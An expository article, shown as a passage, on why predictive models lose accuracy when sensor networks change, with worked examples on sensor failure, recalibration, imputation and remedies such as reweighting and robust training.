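# Predictive models under feature shift in changing sensor networks: why accuracy falls and which remedies have been tested

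## How sensor networks change and which kind of shift each change causes

Feature shift is a change in a predictive model's inputs between training and use. Sensor networks produce it constantly, because sensors age and fail, and technicians recalibrate them, replace them and install more. A model trained on earlier readings of air, water, traffic or machinery stays the same as the network changes, and its predictions often get worse. Feature shift is part of the study of dataset shift, a field of statistics and machine learning that covers every kind of difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on.

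A *feature* is one input to a model. In a sensor network, it is usually one sensor's reading or a summary such as an hourly average. *Training* means fitting the model to past examples with recorded features and outcomes. *Deployment* means using the model on new data before the outcome is known. The training data are also called the *source*, and the deployment data are called the *target*.

In this invented example, a monitoring station in a pine forest has four sensors, which measure air temperature, humidity, smoke particles and carbon monoxide. Every ten minutes, a model uses the four readings to estimate the probability that a fire is burning within a kilometre. Three years of rangers' reports supplied the outcomes for training.

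### The joint distribution and the three classical shifts

Write x for the list of four readings and y for the outcome, 1 for a fire and 0 for none. The joint distribution p(x,y) gives the probability of every combination of readings and outcome. It splits into two factors in either of two ways:

p(x,y) = p(x) · p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y)

Here p(x) is how often each combination of readings occurs, with or without a fire, and p(y|x), which the model is trained to estimate, is the probability of a fire given the readings. The term p(y) is how often fires occur, and p(x|y) is how often each combination of readings occurs when there is a fire, or when there is none.

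Both splits are always algebraically valid, but which one is useful depends on whether the features cause the outcome or the outcome causes the features. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) draw this distinction in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*. Credit card fraud is of the first kind, because the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, while medical diagnosis is of the second, because the disease produces the symptoms. The forest station involves both, since heat and dry air help to start fires, which then produce smoke and carbon monoxide.

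Dataset shift is any difference at all between the source and target versions of p(x,y). The three classical kinds are narrower.

In *covariate shift*, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends this as the natural assumption when x causes y.

In *label shift*, called prior probability shift in older work, p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses medical diagnosis as a motivating example. An epidemic makes a disease more common, but patients with the disease still have the usual symptoms.

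In *concept shift*, the relation p(y|x) changes. If foresters clear the undergrowth around the station, the same four readings on a hot, dry afternoon indicate a lower risk than they did a year earlier.

These definitions overlap more than they seem to, because label shift also changes p(y|x). Suppose fires burn in 1 per cent of the ten-minute intervals, and the smoke reading is high in 90 per cent of the intervals with a fire and in 2 per cent of those without. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a fire given a high reading is 0.009/(0.009 + 0.0198), or about 31 per cent. Then a campsite opens, and fires burn in 5 per cent of the intervals, while the rates of high readings with and without a fire stay the same. The probability of a fire given a high reading rises to 0.045/(0.045 + 0.019), or about 70 per cent, but the old model still gives 31 per cent. A table in *Binary Quantification and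 Dataset Shift* (2023) likewise shows that p(x), p(y) and p(y|x) all change under label shift and only p(x|y) stays the same. To keep the terms distinct, it is best to use "label shift" wherever p(x|y) stays the same, and "concept shift" where both p(y|x) and p(x|y) change.

Under covariate shift, p(y|x) stays the same, so a model that had learned it perfectly would still be correct. Accuracy falls because no model learns it perfectly. Either the model was trained on few examples from the region into which the readings have moved, or it is too simple a curve and fitted well only where most of the old data lay. Moreno-Torres and colleagues illustrate the harm of covariate shift with an example that does not meet their own definition. They give each of two classes its own bell curve and move the centre of one curve from 1.5 to 0.5, which also moves the best dividing line between the classes.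 That line depends only on p(y|x), so p(y|x) must have changed too.

### Six events at one station

The table covers six events at the station, one at a time. In the first four, only the instruments change and the forest stays the same.

| Event | What changes | What stays the same | Kind of shift | Does the input list still fit the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The smoke sensor dies | The smoke column carries no information; further effects depend on what fills the gap | p(y), and the joint distribution of the other three readings and the outcome | Feature-set change | No, one input too few |
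| A wind sensor joins the station | Nothing in the old columns | The whole of p(x,y) for the old inputs | Feature-set change | No, one input too many, which the model can ignore |
| A thermometer with another calibration replaces the old one | p(x), p(y\|x) and p(x\|y) | p(y) | Altered feature | Yes |
| The thermometer drifts | The same three, a little more each month | p(y) | Altered feature | Yes |
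| A drought brings heat outside the usual range | p(x), and usually p(y) | p(y\|x), if nothing unmeasured matters | Covariate shift | Yes |
| Fires become more frequent | p(y), and through it p(x) and p(y\|x) | p(x\|y), if the new fires resemble the old | Label shift | Yes |

When the smoke sensor fails, the model still needs four numbers, and the kind of shift depends on what the data logger writes in the empty slot. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) analyzes data in which missing values are replaced with zeros. If each gap is flagged and the model receives the flag as an input, a change in the rate of gaps is a covariate shift, because the share of flagged rows changes but the relationship between inputs and label does not. Without flags, the change is neither covariate shift nor label shift, because a zero that once meant clean air can now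 also mean a failed sensor.

Their motivating case came from hospital records. One regional healthcare provider tested 121,329 adults for Covid-19 and recorded 40.5 per cent of them as vaccinated, but public health data for the region put the true share between 75.7 and 90.3 per cent. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded share would rise suddenly without any change in patients' health.

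The result about flags holds only if gaps occur at random or depend only on readings that never go missing. A fire that melts the smoke sensor violates this condition, because the gap is then a sign of fire. Flags also do little to help at a station whose smoke sensor never failed during training, because the model had no flagged rows to learn from.

Adding a wind sensor does not make the old model less accurate, since the new column can be dropped before the data reach the model. *TabFSBench* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of models on tables that lose columns, describes this as the usual treatment. It takes it as established that additions generally do no damage, so its experiments cover only removals. However, a frozen model, one that operators go on using without further training, makes no use of the wind readings, even though wind matters a good deal to fires.

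The replaced thermometer is more treacherous, since the table keeps its shape and no error message appears. Say the new instrument reads two degrees higher than the old one in the same air. A reading of 30 now stands for what used to be 28. For the temperature column, with the other readings held fixed,

p_target(x) = p_source(x − 2) and p_target(y|x) = p_source(y|x − 2)

so both factors of the first split move at once. In the second split only p(x|y) moves, because the forest burns as often as before. On the definitions of Moreno-Torres and colleagues this has an odd consequence. The swap counts as concept shift if y is the cause, and as a combined change of p(x) and p(y|x) if x is the cause. They set combined changes aside as rarer than the others and "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve". *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data*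 (2020) disputes the rarity, on the ground that moving all data points in one direction is enough to cause such a shift. A calibration offset does just that.

*Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (Eastwood, Mason and colleagues, 2021) treats a change in the measuring instrument as a separate case, called *measurement shift*. In its model, an instrument m turns a hidden state of the world, L, into readings, x = m(L). Under measurement shift, m changes but the link between L and the outcome does not, so recovering the old features is enough to recover the old accuracy. At the forest station, where the new thermometer reads two degrees higher than the old one, this means subtracting two degrees. Such a correction cannot undo a concept shift, which the paper illustrates with images in which the label "desk chair" covers different objects in the source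 and the target. Some sensor replacements also lose information permanently. If the new thermometer cannot read above 40 degrees, no formula can recover the higher temperatures.

Drift is the same change happening gradually. A thermometer's offset may grow from a tenth of a degree in spring to half a degree a year later, so there is no single target distribution to correct for, and last month's correction is already slightly wrong. *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025) plots features from real tables whose average, spread and skew all change over time. Such plots cannot show whether the sensor or the environment changed, because a thermometer that drifts up by half a degree produces the same curve as a forest that warms by half a degree.

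The drought looks like the cleanest entry in the table, and it is a covariate shift only on a condition that sensor networks often fail to meet. The station has no instrument for soil moisture. After ten dry weeks, 32 degrees and 20 per cent humidity mean more danger than on a single hot day in a wet summer. Write z for the unmeasured moisture. Then

p(y|x) = Σ p(y|x,z) · p(z|x), summed over the values of z

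and even if p(y|x,z) never changes, the drought changes p(z|x) and therefore p(y|x). A covariate shift on five inputs appears as a concept shift on four. Both *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) and *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) blame missing variables for the prevalence of changes in p(y|x) in tabular data, whereas in images changes in p(x) dominate. The paper on LLM embeddings used 7,650 pairs of source and target places, with data on income, mobility and public insurance, so for sensors the claim is a plausible analogy and not a measurement. The reasoning does carry over, though, and it bears on the first row of the table as well: a sensor that dies turns a measured variable into a missing one, and leaves the remaining relation more exposed to the next drought.

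The campsite causes label shift only if the campers' fires burn in the same weather and give off the same smoke as earlier fires. If people camp only in July, the temperatures that accompany fires also change. If the extra fires come from the drought, the rise in p(y) results from another shift. A rise in the number of fires is therefore not enough to identify the kind of shift.

### Three meanings of "feature shift"

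The literature uses "feature shift" for at least three different things.

For Cheng and colleagues it is a change in the set of columns. They compare the features available in training with those available at test time, and speak of feature decrement when some have gone and feature increment when new ones have arrived. Their illustration is a forest monitored for disease. If new sensors take the place of failed ones and the number of columns stays the same, they file the event under distribution shift. (They don't quite keep to this. Their introduction lists the substitution of traffic equipment, and of weather sensors after a technical upgrade, among the causes of feature shift. That fits only if the new device delivers different quantities from the old.)

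Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye (2021), in *Feature Shift Detection*, define a shift in one sensor relative to the other sensors, without using an outcome y. Sensor j has shifted if, for at least some values of the other readings, the distribution of its reading given those values differs between source and target: p_target(x_j | all others) ≠ p_source(x_j | all others). They had in mind an attacker who takes over a sensor and replays yesterday's data. The replayed readings on their own are distributed as usual, but they no longer agree with those of neighbouring sensors, and a statistical test can detect this mismatch.

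*Domain Adaptation for Time Series Under Feature and Label Shifts* (He, Queen and colleagues, 2023) defines feature shift as a change in p(x) while p(y|x) stays constant, which is covariate shift. *ADATIME* (2022), a benchmark of adaptation methods for time series, rests on the same assumption. He and colleagues name a different sensor set-up as one cause of such shifts, but a different set-up usually changes what a given reading means, as in the thermometer example, and so changes p(y|x) too. In the kind of task they study, p(y|x) can still hold, because a long recording from a motion sensor may contain enough detail to recognise walking under either set-up. Four numbers every ten minutes do not provide that much detail. Their definition of label shift is also broader than the usual one, covering any change in p(y), including classes that exist in only one domain, with no condition on p(x|y).

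Kulinski and colleagues would count the recalibrated thermometer as a feature shift, while Cheng and colleagues would count it as a distribution shift. He and colleagues include its cause in their list, but their formula excludes the shift itself. The drought is a feature shift under He and colleagues' definition but not under Cheng and colleagues'. Kulinski and colleagues would count it as one only if the relationship between heat and humidity changed.

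Moreno-Torres and colleagues counted half a dozen names for dataset shift. One of the definitions of covariate shift they collected requires p(y|x) to change, although the term usually means that p(y|x) stays the same. They chose "dataset shift" as the general term, following the book *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009).

From here on, *feature shift* means any change between training and deployment in which inputs arrive or in what an input measures. It takes two forms. In a *feature-set change*, inputs appear or disappear, so the model's input list no longer matches the data. An *altered feature* stays in the list but measures differently, for example because a sensor has drifted or been replaced. Unusual weather and a rise in the number of fires are not feature shifts, although either may occur at the same time as one.

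### What each remedy takes for granted

The type of shift matters because each remedy assumes that some part of the joint distribution has not changed. Reweighting, for instance, multiplies each training example by an importance weight, the ratio of its target probability to its source probability, so that the old data resemble the new. Computing the full ratio, p_target(x,y)/p_source(x,y), requires outcomes from the target. If p(y|x) has not changed, the ratio reduces to p_target(x)/p_source(x). If p(x|y) has not changed, which is called label shift, it reduces to p_target(y)/p_source(y). *Class Probability Matching Using Kernel Methods for Label Shift Adaptation* (2023) starts from these two reductions. Readings without outcomes are enough to estimate the ratio for x and, under label shift, the ratio for y.

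The same methods have no effect or do harm when applied to the wrong event. After the thermometer swap, weights on x give more importance to training days that really were hotter, but the model still treats a reading of 30 as if the temperature were really 30. A correction for label shift estimates the new frequency of fires from how often the model now predicts one, so if the smoke sensor has begun to read high, the estimate will be too high as well. The remedy for measurement shift can instead remove a real change. Eastwood and colleagues store a summary of the features from training and adjust the model until the features from deployment match it. In a real drought, that procedure would remove the signal of heat that the station is meant to detect.

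Without outcomes, the data can't show which assumption about the shift holds. Tasche (2023) explains that many joint distributions of features and labels fit the same observed readings exactly, so the analyst has to add a constraint from outside the data, typically by assuming either label shift or covariate shift. Suppose the station reports twice as many high smoke values this month. There may be more fires, more dust in the dry air, or a dirty lens on the sensor. More readings from the same four instruments would not narrow this down, but a ranger's confirmed reports or a second smoke sensor beside the first would.

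Real changes can combine more than one kind of shift. In a network with an ageing sensor and a new campsite, both p(y) and p(x|y) shift. *RLSbench* (2023), a large comparison of adaptation methods, found existing methods brittle when both may shift.

### What theory, controlled experiments and recordings can establish

Zhou and colleagues prove that when values go missing at random without a flag, the best linear model from the source can do arbitrarily worse in the target than always predicting the average. This is a worst-case result, and it does not show how often real stations come close to it.

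In a controlled experiment, the experimenter creates the shift and therefore knows which factor changed. *TAFFY* (2026), a paper on a general-purpose model for tables, picks a random centre μ among the features and gives each row the weight exp(−τ‖x − μ‖), so that rows near the centre count for more. A larger τ concentrates the weight more sharply. Because the weight depends only on the features, p(y|x) stays fixed wherever the new data lie. Changing the readings themselves is harder because, according to the 2024 survey of evaluation methods, the experimenter can rarely be sure that the outcome would have stayed the same. For example, if the temperature in a row is raised by ten degrees, nobody knows whether there would have been a fire.

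Deleting a column avoids this problem, because a dead sensor has no effect on the forest and the recorded outcome remains true. Removal experiments such as those of Cheng and colleagues can therefore isolate the effect of losing an input, but they cannot reproduce a realistic pattern of failure. Researchers choose columns at random or by their correlation with the outcome, while real sensors fail in frost, in storms, or together with everything else on the same power supply.

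Recordings from networks that changed in operation contain real failures in realistic proportions, and only they can show how much accuracy is lost in practice. However, they make it hard to tell how much each cause contributed. If the thermometer drifts, two summers are dry and the campsite opens over the same three years, the readings reveal only the combined effect on accuracy. Separating the effects requires information from outside the readings, such as a maintenance log, a reference instrument, or a few weeks in which the operator ran the old sensor and its replacement side by side.

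## Theory of the loss when an input disappears, changes or is added

How much accuracy a model loses when a sensor fails depends on how heavily the model relies on that sensor and how well the remaining sensors can replace it.

Two roads merge, and each has a traffic counter before the junction. X1 and X2 are the two readings, expressed as deviations from their long-run averages and scaled to a variance of 1. Both rise at rush hour, and their correlation is 0.8. The outcome Y is the traffic just after the junction:

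Y = X1 + X2 + noise

The noise has a variance of 0.25 and represents side-street cars that pass neither counter. We assume that the readings are jointly normal, so the best prediction of one from the other is a straight line, and that the counters fail for reasons unrelated to traffic.

### How the loss divides

With plenty of training data, a model learns to predict X1 + X2. Its mean squared error (the average squared difference between prediction and outcome) is 0.25, the lowest any model can achieve with these inputs.

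When counter 2 fails, the software fills in the counter's training average, 0, so the frozen model's prediction is X1. This leaves out both X2 and the noise, so the error is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25.

Refitting the model on counter 1 alone gives a lower error. Given X1, the average of X2 is 0.8·X1, so the best prediction of Y is 1.8·X1. The error is then 0.61, which is the variance of the part of X2 that X1 cannot predict (1 − 0.8² = 0.36) plus the noise variance (0.25).

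The failure therefore raised the error by 1.00. Of this, 0.36 comes from missing information, which no treatment of the remaining data can restore. The other 0.64 is avoidable because it comes only from keeping the old weight on counter 1.

The same split holds for any correctly fitted linear model. Let β be the weight on the failed sensor, σ² the variance of its readings, and R² the share of that variance that the surviving sensors can predict. Then

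loss from mean fill = β²σ² = β²σ²(1 − R²) + β²σ²R²

The first term on the right is the loss from missing information and the second is avoidable loss, so the avoidable share is R². With two sensors, R² is the squared correlation between them.

| Correlation between the counters | Error with mean fill | Error after refitting | Missing information | Avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0 |
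| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 0.95 | 1.25 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The second column never changes, so redundancy between sensors does not protect a frozen model with mean fill, although it does increase how much a better treatment can recover.

Simultaneous failures cause a larger loss than the sum of the losses from single failures when the sensors are positively correlated and their weights have the same sign. If a third road is added and every pair of counters has a correlation of 0.8, the loss is 1.00 after one failure and 3.60 after two, because the two missing readings tend to be high or low together. Refitting recovers 71 per cent of the loss in both cases.

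For a non-linear model, write f for the best prediction from all sensors and g for the prediction after the fill. The loss is

E[Var(f | survivors)] + E[(E[f | survivors] − g)²]

where E is an average and "survivors" means the readings that still arrive. The first term is again missing information. The second is the squared gap between the prediction the model makes and the best one still possible.

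Traffic data suggest that the avoidable part can be substantial. *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors* (2026) used ridge regression to reconstruct the readings of dead sensors from the live ones. When the whole pool of failing sensors was dead, forecast errors were 38.5 per cent lower than with mean fill on one data set and 20.3 per cent lower on another. These percentages are not estimates of R², because in coupled forecasters a bad input also affects the forecasts for other sensors.

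### Why a filled-in failure is not covariate shift

Under covariate shift, the same inputs must have the same distribution of outcomes before and after the change. The sensor failure breaks this condition when, for example, counter 1 reads 2 and the second column contains 0. In the training data, the 0 is a real measurement, and Y averages 2 with a variance of 0.25. After the failure, the 0 carries no information about the second road. Given a reading of 2 on the first road, the second is probably busy too, and Y averages 3.6 with a variance of 0.61.

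In general, at the filled value the correct prediction changes from X1 to 1.8·X1. So p(y|x) has changed, although nothing happened to the traffic. p(y) is the same as before and p(x|y) has changed, so this is not label shift either.

The distribution of inputs also changes, which can hide the problem. When counter 1 reads 2, a true reading of 0 on counter 2 is rare, because it is more than two and a half standard deviations below the value expected from counter 1. Importance weights would not help, because they would give more weight to training rows with X2 close to 0, and in those rows X1 is the correct prediction.

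### Other ways to fill the gap

Mean fill is the best constant for a frozen linear model. Filling with a constant c adds β²(σ² + (c − μ)²) to the loss, where μ is the sensor's average, so the loss is lowest when c = μ. Zero is a poor choice unless the readings are centred. For a barometer that averages 1,013 hectopascals with a standard deviation of 10, zero fill would add about ten thousand times as much loss as mean fill. Software often writes zero by default, however, and *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026) describes zero fill as the implicit behaviour of the preprocessing pipeline it tests.

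The same paper calls carrying the last valid reading forward the most natural choice for real-time control. In the two-counter example, the loss from this method is 2(1 − r), where r is the correlation between the counter's current traffic and its traffic at the last valid reading. This is lower than the loss from mean fill only when r is above 0.5, which is probably the case for a gap of a few minutes. For a counter that failed last month, r is close to 0 and the loss is close to 2.00, about twice that of mean fill.

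Neighbouring sensors' readings are a better substitute for the missing value. *Online and Batch Learning Algorithms for Data with Missing Features* (2011) replaces a failed sensor's reading with a weighted average of its neighbours' readings, which in effect transfers the failed sensor's weight in the model to them. Copying counter 1's reading into the second column makes the frozen model predict 2·X1, with an error of 0.65. Filling the column with 0.8·X1 instead makes the prediction 1.8·X1 and lowers the error to 0.61, which removes all of the avoidable loss without changing the model.

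That last result depends on the model being linear. Suppose the outcome contained X2² instead of X2. The fill would contribute (0.8·X1)², but the correct average is (0.8·X1)² + 0.36, because the square of an uncertain quantity is on average larger than the square of its mean. *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (2019) shows this with a similar equation, where filling with the conditional average works when the two inputs are identical but fails when noise makes them differ.

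### Trees and neural networks under a constant fill

A linear model multiplies the fill by a weight, so its prediction changes continuously with the fill. A typical neural network is more flexible but also continuous, and outside the range of its training data its prediction often follows a nearly straight line, so a fill of −999 can push the prediction to absurd values.

A decision tree only compares a reading with thresholds, so it sends −999 down the same branch as the lowest genuine reading. Its prediction also stays within the range of the training outcomes. However, the prediction can jump when a reading crosses a threshold. For example, a tree that splits once, on whether X2 is above 0, has an error of 1.79 while the counter works. After the counter fails, mean fill sets X2 to 0, so every row takes the lower branch and the tree always predicts −1.44. The error rises to 5.91, compared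 with 3.85 for always predicting the average of Y. A fill of 0.01 would have sent every row down the upper branch. Deep trees and large ensembles have many thresholds in different places, which makes the jumps smaller.

Filled gaps have a different effect if the training data also contain them. A tree can isolate the exact fill value between two thresholds and grow a separate branch for it. A network has to fit a sharp change in its output around that value, which is harder when genuine readings lie close by. *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) reviews proofs that filling gaps with a constant and then training the model approaches the best possible prediction under any pattern of missingness, provided the model is flexible enough and the pattern stays the same. Linear models are not flexible enough. An out-of-range constant can therefore suit a model trained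 on it, but the average is safer for a frozen linear model that was not.

Zhou and colleagues compared the model types on two synthetic data sets. The source was missing 90 per cent of one input and 10 per cent of the other, and the target had the two rates reversed. Zeros marked the gaps, without flags. Where the two inputs were copies of each other, the unadjusted linear model had an error of 1.259 times the variance of the outcome, against 0.166 for the boosted trees and 0.184 for the network. The trees did as well as trees trained on labelled target data. On the second data set, where the inputs differed, the network did best of the three unadjusted models, at 0.321, followed by the trees at 0.475 and the linear model at 1.103. (The noise variance of 1 that the paper states would put a floor of about 0.8 under all these scores, so only the ranking is safe to use.)

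No one type of model is best in general, either. In *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026), a benchmark that also fills failed channels with their training means, a neural network called TST-ISensD kept more of its accuracy than any other model. It ranked significantly above CatBoost, a tree-based model, but also above three other networks. *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025) warns of a weakness in trees that learn to avoid missing inputs: their paths depend on which values were missing in training, so a variable treated as always available can be absent in deployment.

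### Altered and added sensors

Suppose that counter 2 still works but now reports g·X2 + d, where g is the gain and d the offset. The frozen model adds this to X1, and its loss is

(1 − g)² + d²

With a gain g of 1.2 and an offset d of half a standard deviation, the loss is 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29. Anyone who knows g and d can avoid all of it, as with the recalibrated thermometer. A gain of 0 with no offset corresponds to the failed counter whose missing readings are filled with the mean, and this is the only case in which none of the loss can be avoided.

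The formula also shows when a faulty sensor is worse than none. With the gain intact, an offset above 0.6 raises the loss by more than the 0.36 added by dropping the counter and refitting. With an offset above 1, even replacing the counter's readings with their mean in the frozen model would give a lower loss.

Noise is harder to correct than a wrong scale. If counter 2 ages and adds random error with variance 0.36 to its readings, the frozen model's loss rises by 0.36. The best refitted model gives less weight to counter 2 and more to counter 1, which halves the increase to 0.18.

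Adding a sensor is the reverse of losing one. If only counter 1 existed during training, the model predicts 1.8·X1 with an error of 0.61. When counter 2 is installed later, ignoring it leaves the error at 0.61, while using it would reduce the error by 0.36. If the correlation between the two counters were 0.95, the reduction would be only 0.10.

Achieving that improvement requires outcomes recorded after the installation, and at first there are few. Hou and Zhou (2016), in *One-Pass Learning with Incremental and Decremental Features*, note that a model trained only on this short period tends to overfit. Their method covers both old sensors that disappear and new ones that are added. While the old sensors still work, it trains one model on all inputs and a second on those that will survive, with a penalty for disagreement between the two. When the new sensors arrive, the second model's prediction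 becomes an input alongside their readings. In the two-counter example, with ample data and no penalty on large weights, the second model is 1.8·X1. The method thus removes the avoidable loss before the failure happens, but it can be used only when it is known in advance which sensors will disappear.

### Changing rates of missing data

Many sensors fail intermittently. Zhou and colleagues call a change in how data go missing *missingness shift*. Their main results assume that the joint distribution of true readings and outcomes stays the same. They also assume that each sensor loses readings at its own fixed but unknown rate, independently of everything else, and that a lost reading is recorded as a zero with no flag. Outcomes are available only for the source.

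The true rates generally cannot be recovered from such data, because some zeros may be real readings. But non-zero readings must be genuine, so the ratio of their share in the target to their share in the source gives the relative change. If a sensor delivered 80 per cent of its readings in training and delivers 40 per cent now, half of the readings that used to arrive are missing, and the relative missingness rate r is 0.5. Deleting a random half of that sensor's remaining training readings produces labelled data that look like the target, and any type of model can train on them.

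This works only if no sensor's rate of missing data has fallen, since nobody can restore readings that the source never recorded. For linear models, a formula handles both rises and falls in the rate. With centred readings, it multiplies a sensor's variance and its covariance with the outcome by 1 − r, and the covariance between sensors i and j by (1 − r_i)(1 − r_j). The best weights are then calculated from these values as in ordinary regression.

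If counter 2 loses half its readings, the frozen model's average error is 0.75. The formula gives the prediction 1.59·X1 + 0.53·X2, with an average error of 0.51. A system that knows which readings are missing could switch between the full model and 1.8·X1, for an average error of 0.43. *Naive imputation implicitly regularizes high-dimensional linear models* (2023) uses the term imputation bias for the gap between the 0.51 error of the best linear model on zero-filled data and the 0.25 error of the best one on complete data. If counter 2 fails completely, r is 1 and the formula returns 1.8·X1. None of these calculations requires outcomes recorded after the failure.

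An operator can also prepare for an expected rate of missing values. Žliobaitė and Hollmén (2015), in *Optimizing Regression Models for Data Streams with Missing Values*, derive the linear weights that minimise the expected error at a given rate. Such weights give up some accuracy when all inputs work to reduce the error when one is missing. The weights above have an error of 0.65 when counter 2 is out and 0.37 when both counters work, compared with 0.25 for the original model when both work.

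Negative correlation between inputs can make a frozen model worse than a constant guess. Zhou and colleagues prove their worst-case result with two inputs that nearly cancel. For instance, let X2 = −3·X1 + u and Y = 3·X1 + X2 + v, where X1, u and v are independent with variance 1. Y then equals u + v and has a variance of 2. If sensor 1 fails, the frozen model predicts X2 and has a mean squared error of 10, five times that of always predicting the average. Refitting the model reduces the error to 1.9. Sensors whose readings rise and fall together, with weights of the same sign, do not produce this effect.

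The adjustments made predictions worse when tested on real hospital data. Zhou and colleagues trained linear models to predict deaths within 48 hours at one hospital and tested them at another, in both directions. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a patient who died above one who survived. The unadjusted models scored 0.593 and 0.576, and both adjustments lowered the score in each direction. The assumptions behind the adjustments very likely did not hold, because the hospitals probably differed in more than their missing data and doctors order tests based on a patient's condition. These assumptions would also fail at the forest station if a fire melted the smoke sensor.

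Catoire and colleagues give another example of an informative gap, a patient who cannot say which drugs she takes because she has a brain injury. They distinguish the probability of the outcome given the observed values alone from its probability given those values and the pattern of gaps. Using the pattern improves predictions while the reasons for gaps stay the same, but a new reason can cancel the improvement. One way to use the pattern is to fit a separate model for each one. However, the number of patterns can double with every added sensor, and a pattern absent from the training data has no model. The alternative is to train each model on all rows that contain the sensors it needs. An engineer can obtain 1.8·X1 this way from years in which counter 2 worked perfectly. Catoire and colleagues caution that this method is not correct in general when gaps are informative.

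### Worst-case deletion

Models of nearly equal accuracy can differ greatly in how much their error grows when a sensor fails. If the two counters had a correlation of 0.95, X1 + X2 would have an error of 0.25 and 2·X1 an error of 0.35. When counter 1 fails, the error of X1 + X2 rises to 1.25 and that of 2·X1 to 4.15. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, argues more broadly that standard tests of accuracy do not reveal such differences.

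Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, train against the worst possible deletion, without assuming any failure rate. Their classifier is linear, with classes y = ±1 and a weight w_j for each feature x_j. An ordinary support vector machine penalises each training example by its hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·w·x), which is zero once the example lies far enough on the correct side. The robust version imagines an adversary who sets K features to zero in each example and chooses the ones whose loss hurts most. The penalty becomes

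max(0, 1 − y·w·x + s)

where s is the sum of the K largest contributions y·w_j·x_j. Training minimises the total penalty plus a term that discourages large weights. Globerson and Roweis show that this is a quadratic program, which standard software can solve exactly.

This adversary is too powerful a model of sensor failure, because it can delete different features from each example, while a dead sensor's readings are missing from all of them. Globerson and Roweis also formulate a version that deletes the same features from every example, but they can solve it only by checking every set of K features. This is easy for one failure among four sensors, but ten failures among 300 sensors give more than 10¹⁸ sets to check.

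In their synthetic test with 20 features, the ordinary classifier's error rose as the most informative feature disappeared more often, while the robust classifier's error stayed roughly constant. The robust classifier also degraded less on pairs of handwritten digits with up to 150 of 784 pixels deleted. But the digit tests used only 50 training images per digit, and the researchers chose K on validation images with the same number of deletions as the test images, which an operator cannot do without knowing how many sensors will fail. Dekel and Shamir, in *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, address the same problem with a linear-programming approximation and prove statistical bounds on its risk.

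In a squared-error version of the two-counter example, where either counter may fail but not both, a weight of 1.38 on each counter minimizes the worst-case error. The error is then 0.78 whether one counter fails or neither does. The ordinary model's error is 0.25 when both counters work and 1.25 when one fails. If the software can tell which counter has failed, using a separate model for each case lowers the error to 0.25 when both work and 0.61 when one fails. Worst-case training is therefore mainly useful for failures that go undetected, and even then only if a failed sensor produces the value that training assumed.

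Recent work applies the idea to choosing sensors. *Robust Information Selection for Hypothesis Testing with Misclassification Penalties* (2025) gives a greedy algorithm, with near-optimality guarantees, for choosing information sources that remain useful after some of them fail. *Safe Distributionally Robust Feature Selection under Covariate Shift* (2026) identifies sensors that can be left out because a model would not use them in any of a specified range of environments. Its guarantee covers covariate shift, which does not include the case where a sensor fails and its readings are filled in. The method may therefore exclude a sensor that adds nothing while the others work but is the only backup when one fails.

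### When the correlation changes too

Refitting on the old data assumes that the relationship between the surviving sensors and the lost one has not changed. Suppose that roadworks divert commuters after counter 2 fails, and the correlation between traffic on the two roads falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The refitted model still predicts 1.8·X1, and its loss is now 1 + 0.64 − 2 · 0.8 · 0.4 = 1.00, the same as with mean fill. In this example, refitting beats mean fill only while the correlation stays above half its old value, which no one can check from the remaining counter's readings.

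Li, Hong and colleagues (2026) address this case in *Distributionally Robust Transfer Learning with Structurally Missing Covariates*. They assume that the outcome depends on all the inputs in the same way as before, but let the distribution of the missing inputs given the observed ones change within a set radius. They prove that the best worst-case prediction is the average outcome under the least favourable distribution within that radius, the one that brings predictions closest to zero overall. If the two counters are known only to have a correlation between 0.4 and 0.8, the robust prediction is 1.4·X1. If the correlation stays at 0.8, this prediction's mean squared error is 0.16 above the minimum.

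In a simulation with 15 observed and 5 missing inputs, the method had lower worst-case errors than ordinary training and reweighting. Li and colleagues also tested it on cardiac arrest, using a model trained on 9,755 North American patients and applied to registries in Singapore, Japan and Korea that lack response times, adrenaline doses and blood pH. The method reduced calibration error, the mismatch between predicted and observed frequencies, by at least 45 per cent compared with the best alternative at each site. But this test favours the method, because good outcomes made up 19.3 per cent of the North American cases and only 3.1 to 4.2 per cent of those in the three Asian registries. Almost any method that lowered the predicted probabilities would therefore have improved calibration. In a region with better survival than the North American data, lowering them could make calibration worse.

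## Theory of reweighting, label-shift correction and invariant learning

Importance weighting, label-shift correction and invariant learning are all ways to use old data for prediction under a new distribution. The first two change how much each training example or outcome counts, and the third restricts which relations between inputs and outcome a model may use. All three work best when conditions change but the instruments stay the same, and a change of sensor often breaks the assumption they rely on.

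### The identity behind importance weighting

A deployed model should have a low average loss in the target, where the loss is a penalty for errors, such as the squared error. Outcomes are available only in the source. Write ℓ(x) for the average loss on examples with inputs x, and let the importance weight be w(x) = p_target(x)/p_source(x). Then

Σ p_source(x) · w(x) · ℓ(x) = Σ p_target(x) · ℓ(x), summed over all x

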